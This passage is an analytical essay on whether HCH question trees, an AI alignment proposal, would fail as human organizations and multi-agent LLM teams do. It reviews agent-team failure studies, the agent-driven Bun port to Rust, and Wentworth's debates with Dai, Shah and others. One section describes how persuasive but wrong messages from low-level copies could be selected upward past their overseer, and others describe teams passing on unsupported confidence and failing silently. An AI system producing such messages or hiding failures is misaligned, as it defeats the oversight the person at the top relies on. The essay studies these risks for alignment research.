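### Agent teams and their failure rates

Most studies of AI agent teams use more varied tasks. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues examined popular multi-agent systems, whose agents often have roles such as programmer and tester. Failure rates for six of these systems ranged from 41 percent for AG2, on olympiad mathematics, to 87 percent for AppWorld, whose agents operate simulated apps.

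These rates depend heavily on the conditions of the test. A system called MetaGPT succeeded on 66 percent of a set of programming tasks in one version of the paper and 40 percent in another. The versions may have used different models, tasks or standards of success. The rates also lack a baseline. If a single agent fails 87 percent of the time on the same tasks, dividing the work did not raise the failure rate.

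Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. The models worked alone, as a baseline, and in four kinds of team, with the same tools and the same total budget. Leaving out one withdrawn model on two of the task sets gave 260 combinations of model, task set and working arrangement.

The teams most like a small piece of HCH have a coordinator that splits the task among agents that can't talk to each other, then compares and combines their answers. The table shows how these teams did.

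| Task set | Kind of work | Single agent | Team with coordinator | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on websites | 31.8% | 31.9% | 0% |
| Workbench | Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in software | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19% |
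| PlanCraft | Making objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50% |

The average change is about +1 percent, but −15 percent without the financial tasks. Kim and colleagues found an average change of −0.3 percent across all four kinds of team.

The agents' records make the extremes easy to understand. To assess a merger, one agent can read news about regulators, another can read the company's filings, and a third can study the effect on operations. None of them needs the others' results before starting. To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. The team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents. Only the crafting agent had anything useful to do, and the messages between agents used up the budget.

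That budget is the main reason for caution in applying the result to HCH. The average trial used 4,800 tokens, very roughly 3,600 words, for all the agents together. Giving both sides the same budget is a fair way to test whether dividing work is efficient, and usually it isn't. But HCH's supporters claim that a tree with a vast budget can do more than one person with a small one, and this kind of test can't settle that.

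The study also contains some evidence in favor of HCH. Leaving out a fact that the task had already established was one of the most common errors for single agents, at 16–25 percent. Teams with a coordinator cut the rate to 8 percent, while it stayed at 24 percent for agents that worked separately with nobody comparing their answers. So someone at the top who reads the workers' answers can catch some of what they miss, at least when the answers are short enough to compare.

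Kim and colleagues say that teams stop helping once a single agent can do about 45 percent of the tasks. If so, better models would make division of labour less useful. Their statistics support this less firmly than they suggest. The effect that would show teams becoming less useful as the single agent improves did not pass their strictest test. The effect that passed was that teams do better on tasks where single agents also do well, which is unsurprising. The Terminal-Bench results also fit the claim poorly, since single agents completed only 34 percent of the tasks and adding a coordinator still made performance worse.

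In the same study, teams had only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many errors as single agents on the measure that counts failed tasks. The larger figure, that agents who worked separately amplified errors 17.2 times, measures the extra work that resulted from poor coordination.

Larger teams helped only up to a point. In a smaller test with up to nine agents, one older Google model did best with seven, and a stronger one did best with fewer. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), which varies the number of agents in web development, notes that few earlier studies of software teams had looked at team size, coordination overhead and performance together. All the models Kim and colleagues tested were released by 2025, and newer models may work together better.

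### What goes wrong inside a team

A failed team may still have had a sensible division of labour. *MASLab* (2025) examined unusually bad results from a system called AgentVerse and found that 57 percent of its failures on a set of mathematics problems were formatting errors. In one step, for example, the model sometimes failed to list the required number of agents in a fixed format. A stronger model might avoid these errors without any change to how the system divides the work.

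Other failures look more like the ones that would threaten HCH. Cemri and colleagues sorted them into 14 types. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes their results and attributes 42 percent of the failures to how people specified the task or the system, 37 percent to agents misunderstanding or working against each other, and 21 percent to poor checking of the result. These are shares of the failures, so they don't show how often each problem occurs across all runs.

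*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) analyses 3,211 failed runs and concludes that first errors mattered less than failures to repair them, check answers and reach agreement. In 43 percent of the runs, something went wrong with the moderator or the hierarchy. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often successful runs had the same problems.

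*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two ways this can happen in forecasting. In one case, agents criticized each other's forecasts until a correct minority view disappeared. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. These are single cases. In HCH, copies of Ruth who can't talk to each other can't pressure a dissenter into agreement, but they can easily pass unsupported confidence up the tree, because each sees only the answer below and not the work behind it.

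Isolation changes the mix of failures in other ways too. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares Cemri's list with the failures of agents that keep their information private and work for different people. Some failures on the list, such as losing a shared conversation history, don't arise among these agents, but others get worse and new ones appear. HCH would still have the failures that come from private information, but it would avoid those that come from serving different people, since every copy wants to help with the same question.

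*MAESTRO* (2026) reports that faulty runs frequently finish without any error message, so the user often has no sign that the team has failed. When several AI models were used to judge why runs had failed, their explanations differed, even when they were given the correct answer. A person at the top of a question tree would have neither the correct answer nor an error message.

### The port of Bun

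The best example of agent teams working on real software is the rewrite of Bun, a program for running JavaScript code that has over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that this would have taken a small team of engineers a full year. He did most of it in 11 days with about 50 agent workflows. He discloses at the start of the article that he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025 and makes Claude, the model he used.

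Sumner began by spending about three hours with Claude working out how patterns in the old code should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Agents then wrote a second guide to how long each piece of data should stay in memory. After a trial on three files, he set the agents to work on all 1,448. One agent translated a file, two others looked for mistakes, and another made the corrections.

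After two minutes, the agents were undoing each other's work because they shared one copy of the code and used commands that affected all of it. Sumner had the workflow changed to ban those commands, then split the job among four copies of the code with 16 agents each. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the translation took about two days. None of the translated code compiled at first, and the agents needed about 12 more hours to fix about 1,600 compiler errors.

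The reviewing agents were copies of the same model as the agents that wrote the code, so they could have had the same blind spots. But they saw only the changes, not the reasoning behind them, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one case they noticed that code which compiled and looked plausible would free the same memory twice. So copies can catch some of each other's mistakes if they have different information and a different task, but we can't tell from a few caught mistakes how many the writers and reviewers both missed.

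The new version works. Sumner says that Anthropic's Claude Code has used it since June, and Willison (2026) found evidence of this by inspecting his own copy. Such use is a better test than a benchmark score because many people depend on the result.

Bun is nevertheless an easy case for division of labour. The old program specified exactly what the new one should do, and the work could be divided by file. A test suite with a million assertions could check the result without relying on any agent's opinion. Sumner, who had written the first version of Bun, spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and changing the workflows when something went wrong. Ruth has none of these advantages when she asks a question that nobody has answered before.

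### The attempts that nobody hears about

We can't estimate a success rate for agent teams from Sumner's account, because it covers one attempt that worked. He did not expect the port to work at first. In May, when it already passed 99.8 percent of Bun's tests, he still saw "a very high chance all this code gets thrown out completely", as quoted in devtake's *Jarred Sumner rewrote 960,000 lines of Bun from Zig to Rust*. If he had thrown it out, we would probably have a few posts about an abandoned experiment instead of a detailed account of a success.

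Other teams may have tried a similar port and given up. Companies have little reason to publish such failures, and a team that abandons an experiment after a week may keep no record of it. This is ordinary survivorship bias, and it is worse now that large software projects have become so easy to start.

Collections of failures have the opposite gap, because they leave out the deployments that didn't fail. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* mentions a catalogue of 63 documented incidents in which agents working in real businesses ran out of budget, got stuck in loops or kept retrying without limit. If those came from 1,000 deployments, about 6 percent had a documented incident, but if they came from 100,000, fewer than one in a thousand did. The catalogue would look the same in either case, and neither figure would include failures that people didn't report or never noticed.

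Experiments are much more informative when researchers report every combination they tried. In Kim and colleagues' study, all four kinds of team beat a single agent by 57 to 81 percent on the financial tasks, but lost to it by 39 to 70 percent on the Minecraft tasks. Either result, published alone, would have been accurate but misleading. Even the full results cover only the six task sets the researchers chose. Two of those had just 20 tasks per combination, so each score on them is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

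Ought's relay experiment shows how easily an unimpressive result can go unnoticed. Ought published the basic counts within weeks, but Goldhaber and Evans explained that a full write-up had not been a priority because the experiment was exploratory. The account of a one-line bug that 41 programmers failed to fix could easily have stayed in an old shared document.

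## Whether the record of organizations carries over to HCH

Railways that went over budget and software projects that were abandoned are evidence against HCH only if a question tree would fail for similar reasons. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who thinks companies factor their problems badly, argued in August 2022 that it would. Some people who replied also doubted HCH, but they didn't think the record of companies was a good reason to doubt it.

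Wentworth called his post a rant, and warned that it was one-sided and that his considered opinions were usually kinder. When a reader objected that such posts leave other people to correct the mistakes, he agreed, but said he would probably never write a more careful version. His replies to critics contain much of the argument.

### Why good interfaces are scarce

Wentworth calls HCH "the infinite bureaucracy". He suspects that HCH appeals mainly to people fresh from university, and that anyone who has worked at a technology company with more than a dozen employees knows how bad people are at splitting up problems. This is an appeal to experience, and he asked readers whether theirs agreed.

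His explanation is that good interfaces are hard to find. In his 2020 essay *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource*, he uses "interface" broadly, for anything that translates between two ways of seeing a thing. In one of his examples, a designer asks an engineer to put one part of a web page at the top and leave everything else where it is. The engineer replies that this will push everything else down, and they argue for half an hour even though they want the same page. The designer's software builds pages from the bottom up and the engineer's builds them from the top down, so the same words describe different changes.

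Wentworth's main evidence that good interfaces are scarce is that lawyers, tax accountants and programmers earn good money largely by translating what a customer wants into terms that a complicated system accepts. But this shows only that translation is expensive, which HCH's proponents don't mind. They need Ruth, the network engineer at the top of the question tree, to find a good interface for a problem that nobody has split before. Wentworth thinks people are bad at this, and points out that anyone who could do it reliably would make a lot of money.

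Copies of Ruth would start with the same vocabulary and habits, so they would avoid some of the confusion between designer and engineer. But they would all be network engineers, so if a question needs law and web design, some copies must learn each subject from written material, and they may then start to see the job differently too. The designer and engineer also argued for half an hour, which showed them that something was wrong, whereas a copy who gets one written question may misread it without anybody noticing.

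Wentworth applied the same reasoning to "sandwiching", an experiment that the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra had proposed. A person with a problem but no expertise works with a language model that has the expertise, and together they try to match what a human expert would produce. Wentworth thought the result was predictable from ordinary business, where an owner who knows contract law will usually end up with a better contract than one who has to explain the business to a lawyer. One reply was that sandwiching can measure any technique for getting good results, whether or not the technique splits the problem. Wentworth's comparison also uses a high standard. An owner with a lawyer probably still gets a better contract than the same owner alone, and that is closer to what HCH is meant to do for Ruth.

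### One problem that nobody can divide

Wentworth accepts that many problems divide well, and gives production lines and competitive markets as examples. But he thinks making advanced AI safe involves very many subproblems. If people can't split one without missing something crucial, the whole answer may be wrong.

This claim is too strong. A subproblem that nobody can split does no harm if one worker can solve it whole, so much depends on how long each worker has. Also, a subproblem that blocks one decomposition may not arise in another. If each decomposition has a 36 percent chance of working and Ruth tries three independent ones, the chance that at least one works is 74 percent. With five, it is 89 percent.

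Those extra attempts help only if Ruth can tell which one worked. When a decomposition leaves out a crucial consideration, the tree still returns an answer that looks complete, and Ruth may have five such answers with no way to choose between them.

A commenter objected that groups plainly achieve things individuals cannot, and said that startups backed by the investment firm Y Combinator sell for amounts roughly in proportion to their headcount. Wentworth replied that a hundred people get more done in a month because they work a hundred times as many hours. HCH needs the group to get more done without anyone doing a large share of the job. He also thought that success leads companies to hire, and recalled that Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. The commenter then wondered whether large companies work on divisible problems by definition, since otherwise they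 would have no reason to hire more people. If so, their success is weak evidence about problems in general.

Another commenter offered a rough rule, based on a handful of mostly programming projects, that a team's speed grows with the square root of its size. A company with 100 employees would then work only ten times as fast as one person. That is a poor return for a company paying 100 salaries, but it could be acceptable for HCH, since a million copies of a person would still work a thousand times as fast as one. But the rule covers only speed, and HCH's supporters also hope for answers that one person would never reach.

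### Conflicting interests and the price of labour

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, replied to Wentworth that organizations differ from HCH in two important ways. Their members have different interests, even when most of them consciously want to help. Members are also expensive, so organizations have to limit how many they use. HCH could add more coordinators if they were free.

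Dai (2019) argues in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that human-level AI would remove much of what limits the size of companies. The cost of coordinating employees grows faster than their number, but copies of one AI system that all serve the same person could coordinate more cheaply.

Coordination gets harder as an organization grows because the number of pairs who may need to communicate grows faster than the number of people. Ten people can form 45 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950. In HCH, a question tree of a hundred copies has only 99 links, because each copy communicates only with the one above it and any below it. But this structure rules out most communication, even between copies who need to compare notes.

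Dai argued from economic theory. Economists use models in which people have different goals to explain why firms exist and where markets waste resources. If everyone in those models had the same goal, most of the waste would disappear, and the existence of large hierarchical firms would be puzzling.

Wentworth read about the same theories and drew a different lesson. He thinks organizations struggle mainly with credit assignment, or working out whose contribution caused a result. If a product fails, a manager has to find out which part was at fault before she can fix it, even if every team would willingly admit its mistakes. Prices also carry information that people would need even if they all shared one goal, such as whether a tonne of steel is more useful in a bridge or in cars.

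One commenter supported Wentworth with a story about a shared house early in the covid-19 pandemic. The residents were spending hours every week negotiating rules about what they could do. They replaced the rules with a charge. Each person could do as they liked, but had to estimate the risk and pay the house $1 for every one-in-a-million chance of catching the disease. After that, they spent far less time negotiating. From the charge, each resident could see how much a risk mattered to the others. They didn't need it to catch cheats, because they trusted each other to report honestly.

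Dai accepted the example, but replied that conflicting interests make such arrangements worse, because each side then has a reason to misstate its price. Working out the costs by hand may also not be much of a problem for HCH, which has unlimited free labour. Dai was fairly sceptical about HCH himself, but he didn't think Wentworth had explained why shared aims and free labour would still not be enough.

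Wentworth's most direct answer was that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who seemed to share the same aims and didn't compete for credit, but still had plenty of coordination problems. This is the right sort of comparison because it holds people's aims roughly constant, but it is one person's recollection. On free labour, he pointed out that most organizations don't spend the largest part of their budget on coordinators, although he would expect them to if adding more coordinators kept helping. But he acknowledged that managers may hire too few because coordinators would compete with them for influence.

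AI agent teams come closer to testing Dai's claim, since the agents have no careers to protect. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, such teams did no better on average than a single agent. So removing rivalry is probably not enough in itself, but the teams had very small budgets, so the experiments don't show what free labour would add.

### Identical workers in an enormous tree

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, also thought Wentworth's comparison missed important differences. The evidence did not surprise him. Before anyone had played Ought's programming relay, he had predicted that one of the harder puzzles would take a relay more than 50 times as long as it would take him, and that the players would probably never solve it.

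Shah's most successful argument was about procedures. When a company adopts an elaborate way of working, every employee has to learn it, so the total training time grows with the number of staff. In a tree made from one AI model, the designers have to teach it only once. If Ruth spent a year working out how to phrase subquestions and what every answer should include, all her copies could start with that knowledge. A company would need 10,000 working years to give 10,000 employees the same preparation.

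Wentworth accepted this, but said that if HCH's advantage depends on a good protocol, the protocol should be central to the proposals, and researchers should be testing it on people now. He gave Ought some credit for doing so. Aircraft carrier crews also show how much a well-rehearsed procedure can achieve, but they mostly rehearse for situations someone has foreseen, while Ruth's protocol would have to work for questions she had never imagined.

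Shah and Wentworth also had different workers in mind. Shah pictured AI systems that do a task about as well as a person but lack a person's other desires, while Wentworth pictured systems that imitate people, including their habit of playing down evidence against their own answers. HCH as originally described consists of copies of a person, so Wentworth's picture fits it better. Shah's might fit a trained system, but he acknowledged that producing such a worker may be the hard part.

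Shah's other argument was about size. If every agent in iterated amplification asks two subquestions, the imagined tree doubles with each round of training. After 100 rounds, the model approximates a bureaucracy of 2^100 agents, or about 1.3 × 10^30. Shah expected the approximation to be fairly bad, but thought a tree of that size would have strategies no human bureaucracy could use.

Wentworth answered that bureaucracies' problems seem to get worse as they grow. He allowed that everything might change at an enormous size, but said people could defend any idea that way. Shah agreed that size is a reason for optimism only if each larger group does at least slightly better than a smaller one. He felt fairly sure that small teams beat individuals, but small teams are still far smaller than HCH.

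Size also causes problems within the tree. With two subquestions each, an answer from the bottom of Shah's tree has to pass through 100 levels. If every worker asked 100 subquestions, the tree would need only 15 levels to hold about as many people, but a worker with 15 minutes would have nine seconds to read each answer and no time left to think about them. Giving workers longer would ease this, but it would also make the tasks larger.

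Shah and Wentworth each imagined a tree of copies of himself. Shah thought a coalition of his copies would do much better than one, once they had time to improve their protocol. Wentworth thought a small team of his copies would also do much better than he could alone, but that they wouldn't end up using very many copies. He added that most people probably expect a bureaucracy of their own copies to outperform real bureaucracies, and that most of them are probably wrong.

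### Spending most of the effort on checking

In a separate discussion, a commenter named Joe accepted most of Wentworth's account of bureaucracies but thought it showed only that HCH would be inefficient. He argued that HCH could spend more than 99 percent of its time guarding against mistakes. Many teams could try different approaches and criticize each other, as scientists do, and most could fail. If each worker can ask 100 subquestions, adding one layer allows a hundred times as much work. Joe expected a cautious HCH tree to be more likely to report that it couldn't answer a question than to give a wrong answer.

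Wentworth replied that Ruth cannot delegate some of the work. Suppose she gets ten conflicting legal opinions and knows too little law to tell real expertise from an impressive fake. She could ask her copies which opinion is best, but then she would have to decide which copies to believe, and asking more copies to judge their answers would leave her with the same problem.

The argument is strong when nobody can observe how an answer turns out, but when the outcome is visible, Ruth can often judge people by their results. Someone who knows nothing about foreign politics can still count how many of an analyst's forecasts come true. Wentworth gives government intelligence as an example of a bureaucracy much like HCH, since it exists to inform the person at the top, and says that in his experience such bodies are as dysfunctional as any other. The forecasting unit that Mandel and Barnes studied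 may have been unusually good, and an office can be unpleasant and slow but still accurate. Even so, the unit's record is some evidence against the idea that these organizations can't produce reliable answers.

When someone raised a possible failure, Joe often replied that the people in HCH could take precautions against it. Wentworth objected that this implies a long, unwritten list of things they must remember to do, and that anyone evaluating the scheme needs to see that list in advance. HCH could try to write the list itself, but only someone who already knew about a missing item would notice that it was missing. Joe replied that this is why the scheme includes a person, since the designers probably wouldn't need one if they could write down everything the person had to do. He was fairly confident that a hand-picked team with good tools and access to HCH would find suitable precautions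 in a couple of weeks.

As Wentworth acknowledged, his objection about missing items applies to all reasoning, including one person thinking alone. It counts against HCH in particular only if dividing the work creates new ways to miss things. His web page example suggests that it does. But a large tree can also look in many more places than one person, and neither side had a way to measure which effect is larger.

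They also disagreed about the top of the tree. Wentworth feared that if Ruth's first question fails to convey what she wants, no one lower down can correct it. Joe proposed that she pass the question unaltered to many teams, and that workers lower down be able to look back at it and ask about anything unclear. Wentworth replied that even the original English wording only approximates what Ruth has in mind. Programmers often build the wrong thing even after hearing the whole problem from the person who wants it solved.

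Joe's remedy would help with isolated subquestions, but it gives up part of factored cognition, because workers who can look up the original question no longer see only a small piece of the problem. Wentworth was less hostile to arrangements that go further in this direction, and thought that copies of himself would do fine in something like a simulated society, with small teams, online forums and rewards for solving problems. He thought that copying people could change a great deal, but that HCH is a terrible way to organize the copies. Joe was less sure about iterated amplification than about HCH, because such elaborate structures would be impractical in a system that someone has to train.

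### How a persuasive mistake could spread

Wentworth thinks that a tree of well-meaning people could still select for bad answers. A copy far down might ignore her task and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, with an argument that sounds compelling but is wrong. The copy above might find it convincing and pass it on. Copies don't pass on mistakes that fail to convince them, so the mistakes that reach the person at the top are the most persuasive ones.

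The effect could be large. If every worker asks 100 subquestions, a tree with five layers of copies has ten billion at the bottom. Suppose one in a billion of these sends a message of this kind, for a total of ten messages. Four more copies must pass on each message before Ruth reads it. If each copy has a 10 percent chance of passing on a given message, the chance that Ruth sees any of the ten is about one in a thousand. If the messages are so persuasive that the chance is 90 percent, she will see six or seven on average.

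Ruth has some defences. She can tell the copies who check log lines to answer only yes or no, which leaves little room for alarming arguments. She can also send each question to several copies and distrust a startling claim that only one of them makes, though this works poorly against a fallacy that all of them are prone to. Shah thought this kind of selection could become a major problem, but knew of no good real-world evidence that it is bad enough by itself to make teams useless.

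Another commenter asked whether the danger would shrink if people in HCH could run experiments. Wentworth said he would be much more optimistic, because workers could then test a claim rather than only argue about it. He therefore seems to object most strongly to trees that answer questions by discussion alone. He also thought that copies of himself would watch for persuasive errors, though he was less hopeful about most other people.

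### What HCH removes, keeps and makes worse

The table sorts causes of failure in real organizations by what would happen to each cause in a simple question tree, where each copy sees only its own question and the answers it receives.

| Cause of failure | Example from organizations | In a simple HCH tree |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting interests | Promoters understate costs to win approval | Gone, if the copies really share one aim |
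| Expensive labour | Managers hire too few coordinators | Gone in the ideal, smaller in a trained system |
| Outside interference | A yearly vote stretches out construction | Mostly gone |
| Specialists who see a job differently | A designer and an engineer misunderstand each other | Smaller, but Ruth's copies lack the specialists' knowledge |
| Honest optimism | Planners expect less trouble than usual | Remains |
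| Unclear goals | The FBI has no final requirements for its software | Remains, with fewer chances to ask |
| Unforeseen connections | A bridge builder's dredger floods a rail tunnel | Worse, because neighbours can't talk |
| Shared blind spots | Three organizations overlook the same faulty switch | Worse, because every copy has the same ones |
| Lost lessons | Olympic organizers disband after each Games | Worse, unless a trained model retains them |

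HCH removes the causes of many inflated budgets and political delays, but it worsens other causes that tend to produce parts that don't fit together and mistakes that nobody notices. Those failures are more dangerous than overruns or delays when somebody intends to rely on the answer. HCH could therefore avoid many of the problems that a database of cost overruns records and still be less reliable than an ordinary company.

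A commenter who had designed complicated devices wrote that ten people can design a better device than any one of them, but that in his experience they have to explain things to each other constantly until their understanding overlaps. They need that overlap to find unforeseen connections. Sometimes the best way to solve a problem with a laser was to change an algorithm, or to find out that the customer's real requirement was slightly different. He thought replacing the ten people with a hundred who each had a tenth of the time would wreck the project.

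Another commenter suggested that bureaucracies work partly because some employees ignore the official division of labour and do whatever is useful, and their bosses understand that this is necessary. Ruth could tell her copies to question their instructions too. But the copy who studied only servers would need to know something about the rest of the network to see that her question was the wrong one.

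### Choosing a reference class

Anyone estimating how often HCH would fail has to decide which past attempts it resembles, and four possible reference classes lead to quite different expectations.

| Reference class | What it shares with HCH | Important difference | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | Many people divide a large job | Physical work and conflicting interests | 42% of English road schemes kept to budget |
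| Software | Written parts must fit together exactly | People can run the product to test it | Owners cancel perhaps a tenth to a third of projects |
| Intelligence analysis | An organization answers questions for a decision maker | Analysts build up years of experience | 94% of one unit's scored forecasts were on the right side |
| Science | Many teams work on new questions | Experiments provide tests, and careers affect what people publish | About half or fewer of the findings held up in most replication projects |

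The choice of reference class changes both how often we should expect HCH to fail and how it will fail. If HCH is like construction, it will often use more computation than Ruth expected, which hardly matters. If it is like software, a substantial share of trees will return nothing useful, but she will usually know when this happens. If it is like intelligence analysis, most of its answers will be right. If it is like science, many of its answers to new questions will look sound but be wrong, which is the worst case for Ruth.

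Averaging the rates doesn't solve the problem. If Ruth gave equal weight to intelligence analysis, where 6 percent of forecasts were on the wrong side, and to science, where half of findings failed to hold up, she would expect 28 percent of her answers to be wrong. But a forecast about a border dispute and a psychology experiment fail in different ways, and she can't learn from the average which one her question resembles.

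One HCH tree may also belong to several classes, since the work is routine at the bottom and closer to original research at the top. Ruth would then learn little from a low error rate on millions of easy questions about how HCH handles the few hard ones her answer depends on.

The usual advice is to choose the narrowest reference class that still has enough cases. For HCH, the narrowest class would be question trees whose workers can't talk to each other, but Ought's small trials and the experiments with AI agents are too few and too limited to give a useful rate. Widening the class to all organizations adds thousands of cases, but most of them have the conversation and shared context that HCH lacks. One of Wentworth's critics suggested looking beyond human institutions, for example to computer programs. Parts of a program often work with only the information that another part sends them,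 much like workers in HCH, but a programmer has already decided how to split the task.

### What a failure rate would prove

Even if we knew the exact failure rate for the right kind of organization, we could conclude little about HCH without knowing why the projects failed. Suppose 40 of every 100 projects in an industry fail, 30 because of conflicting interests and 10 because people divided the work badly. HCH removes the conflicts. If isolation doubles the number of bad divisions, HCH would fail on 20 of the same 100 projects. If instead 10 of the failures came from conflicting interests and 30 from bad divisions, the same doubling would make HCH fail on 60.

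Suppose another industry has only 10 failures in 100, all from bad divisions. By the same reasoning, HCH would fail 20 times there too. Industries with very different records can therefore imply the same failure rate for HCH, so an industry's failure rate neither refutes nor vindicates it.

One commenter on Wentworth's post thought that people could go on forever finding real-world examples for and against dividing problems. Wentworth defended using such examples because they provide far more evidence than experiments do, at much lower cost. He also thought that the examples against it count for more. HCH only works as a general method if people can divide nearly every important problem, so an endless supply of problems that they divide badly would be enough to rule it out.

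This is fair as a reply to someone who cites moon landings as proof that HCH will work. But Wentworth's own examples are selected too, since people are more likely to remember and talk about maddening meetings than a department that does its job. Dividing a problem badly is also different from being unable to divide it, and none of his examples clearly shows a well-funded, well-motivated group stuck on a problem that it couldn't divide. His startups seem to have had shared aims but far fewer resources than an HCH tree, and his business owner who hires a lawyer still gets a contract, though a worse one.
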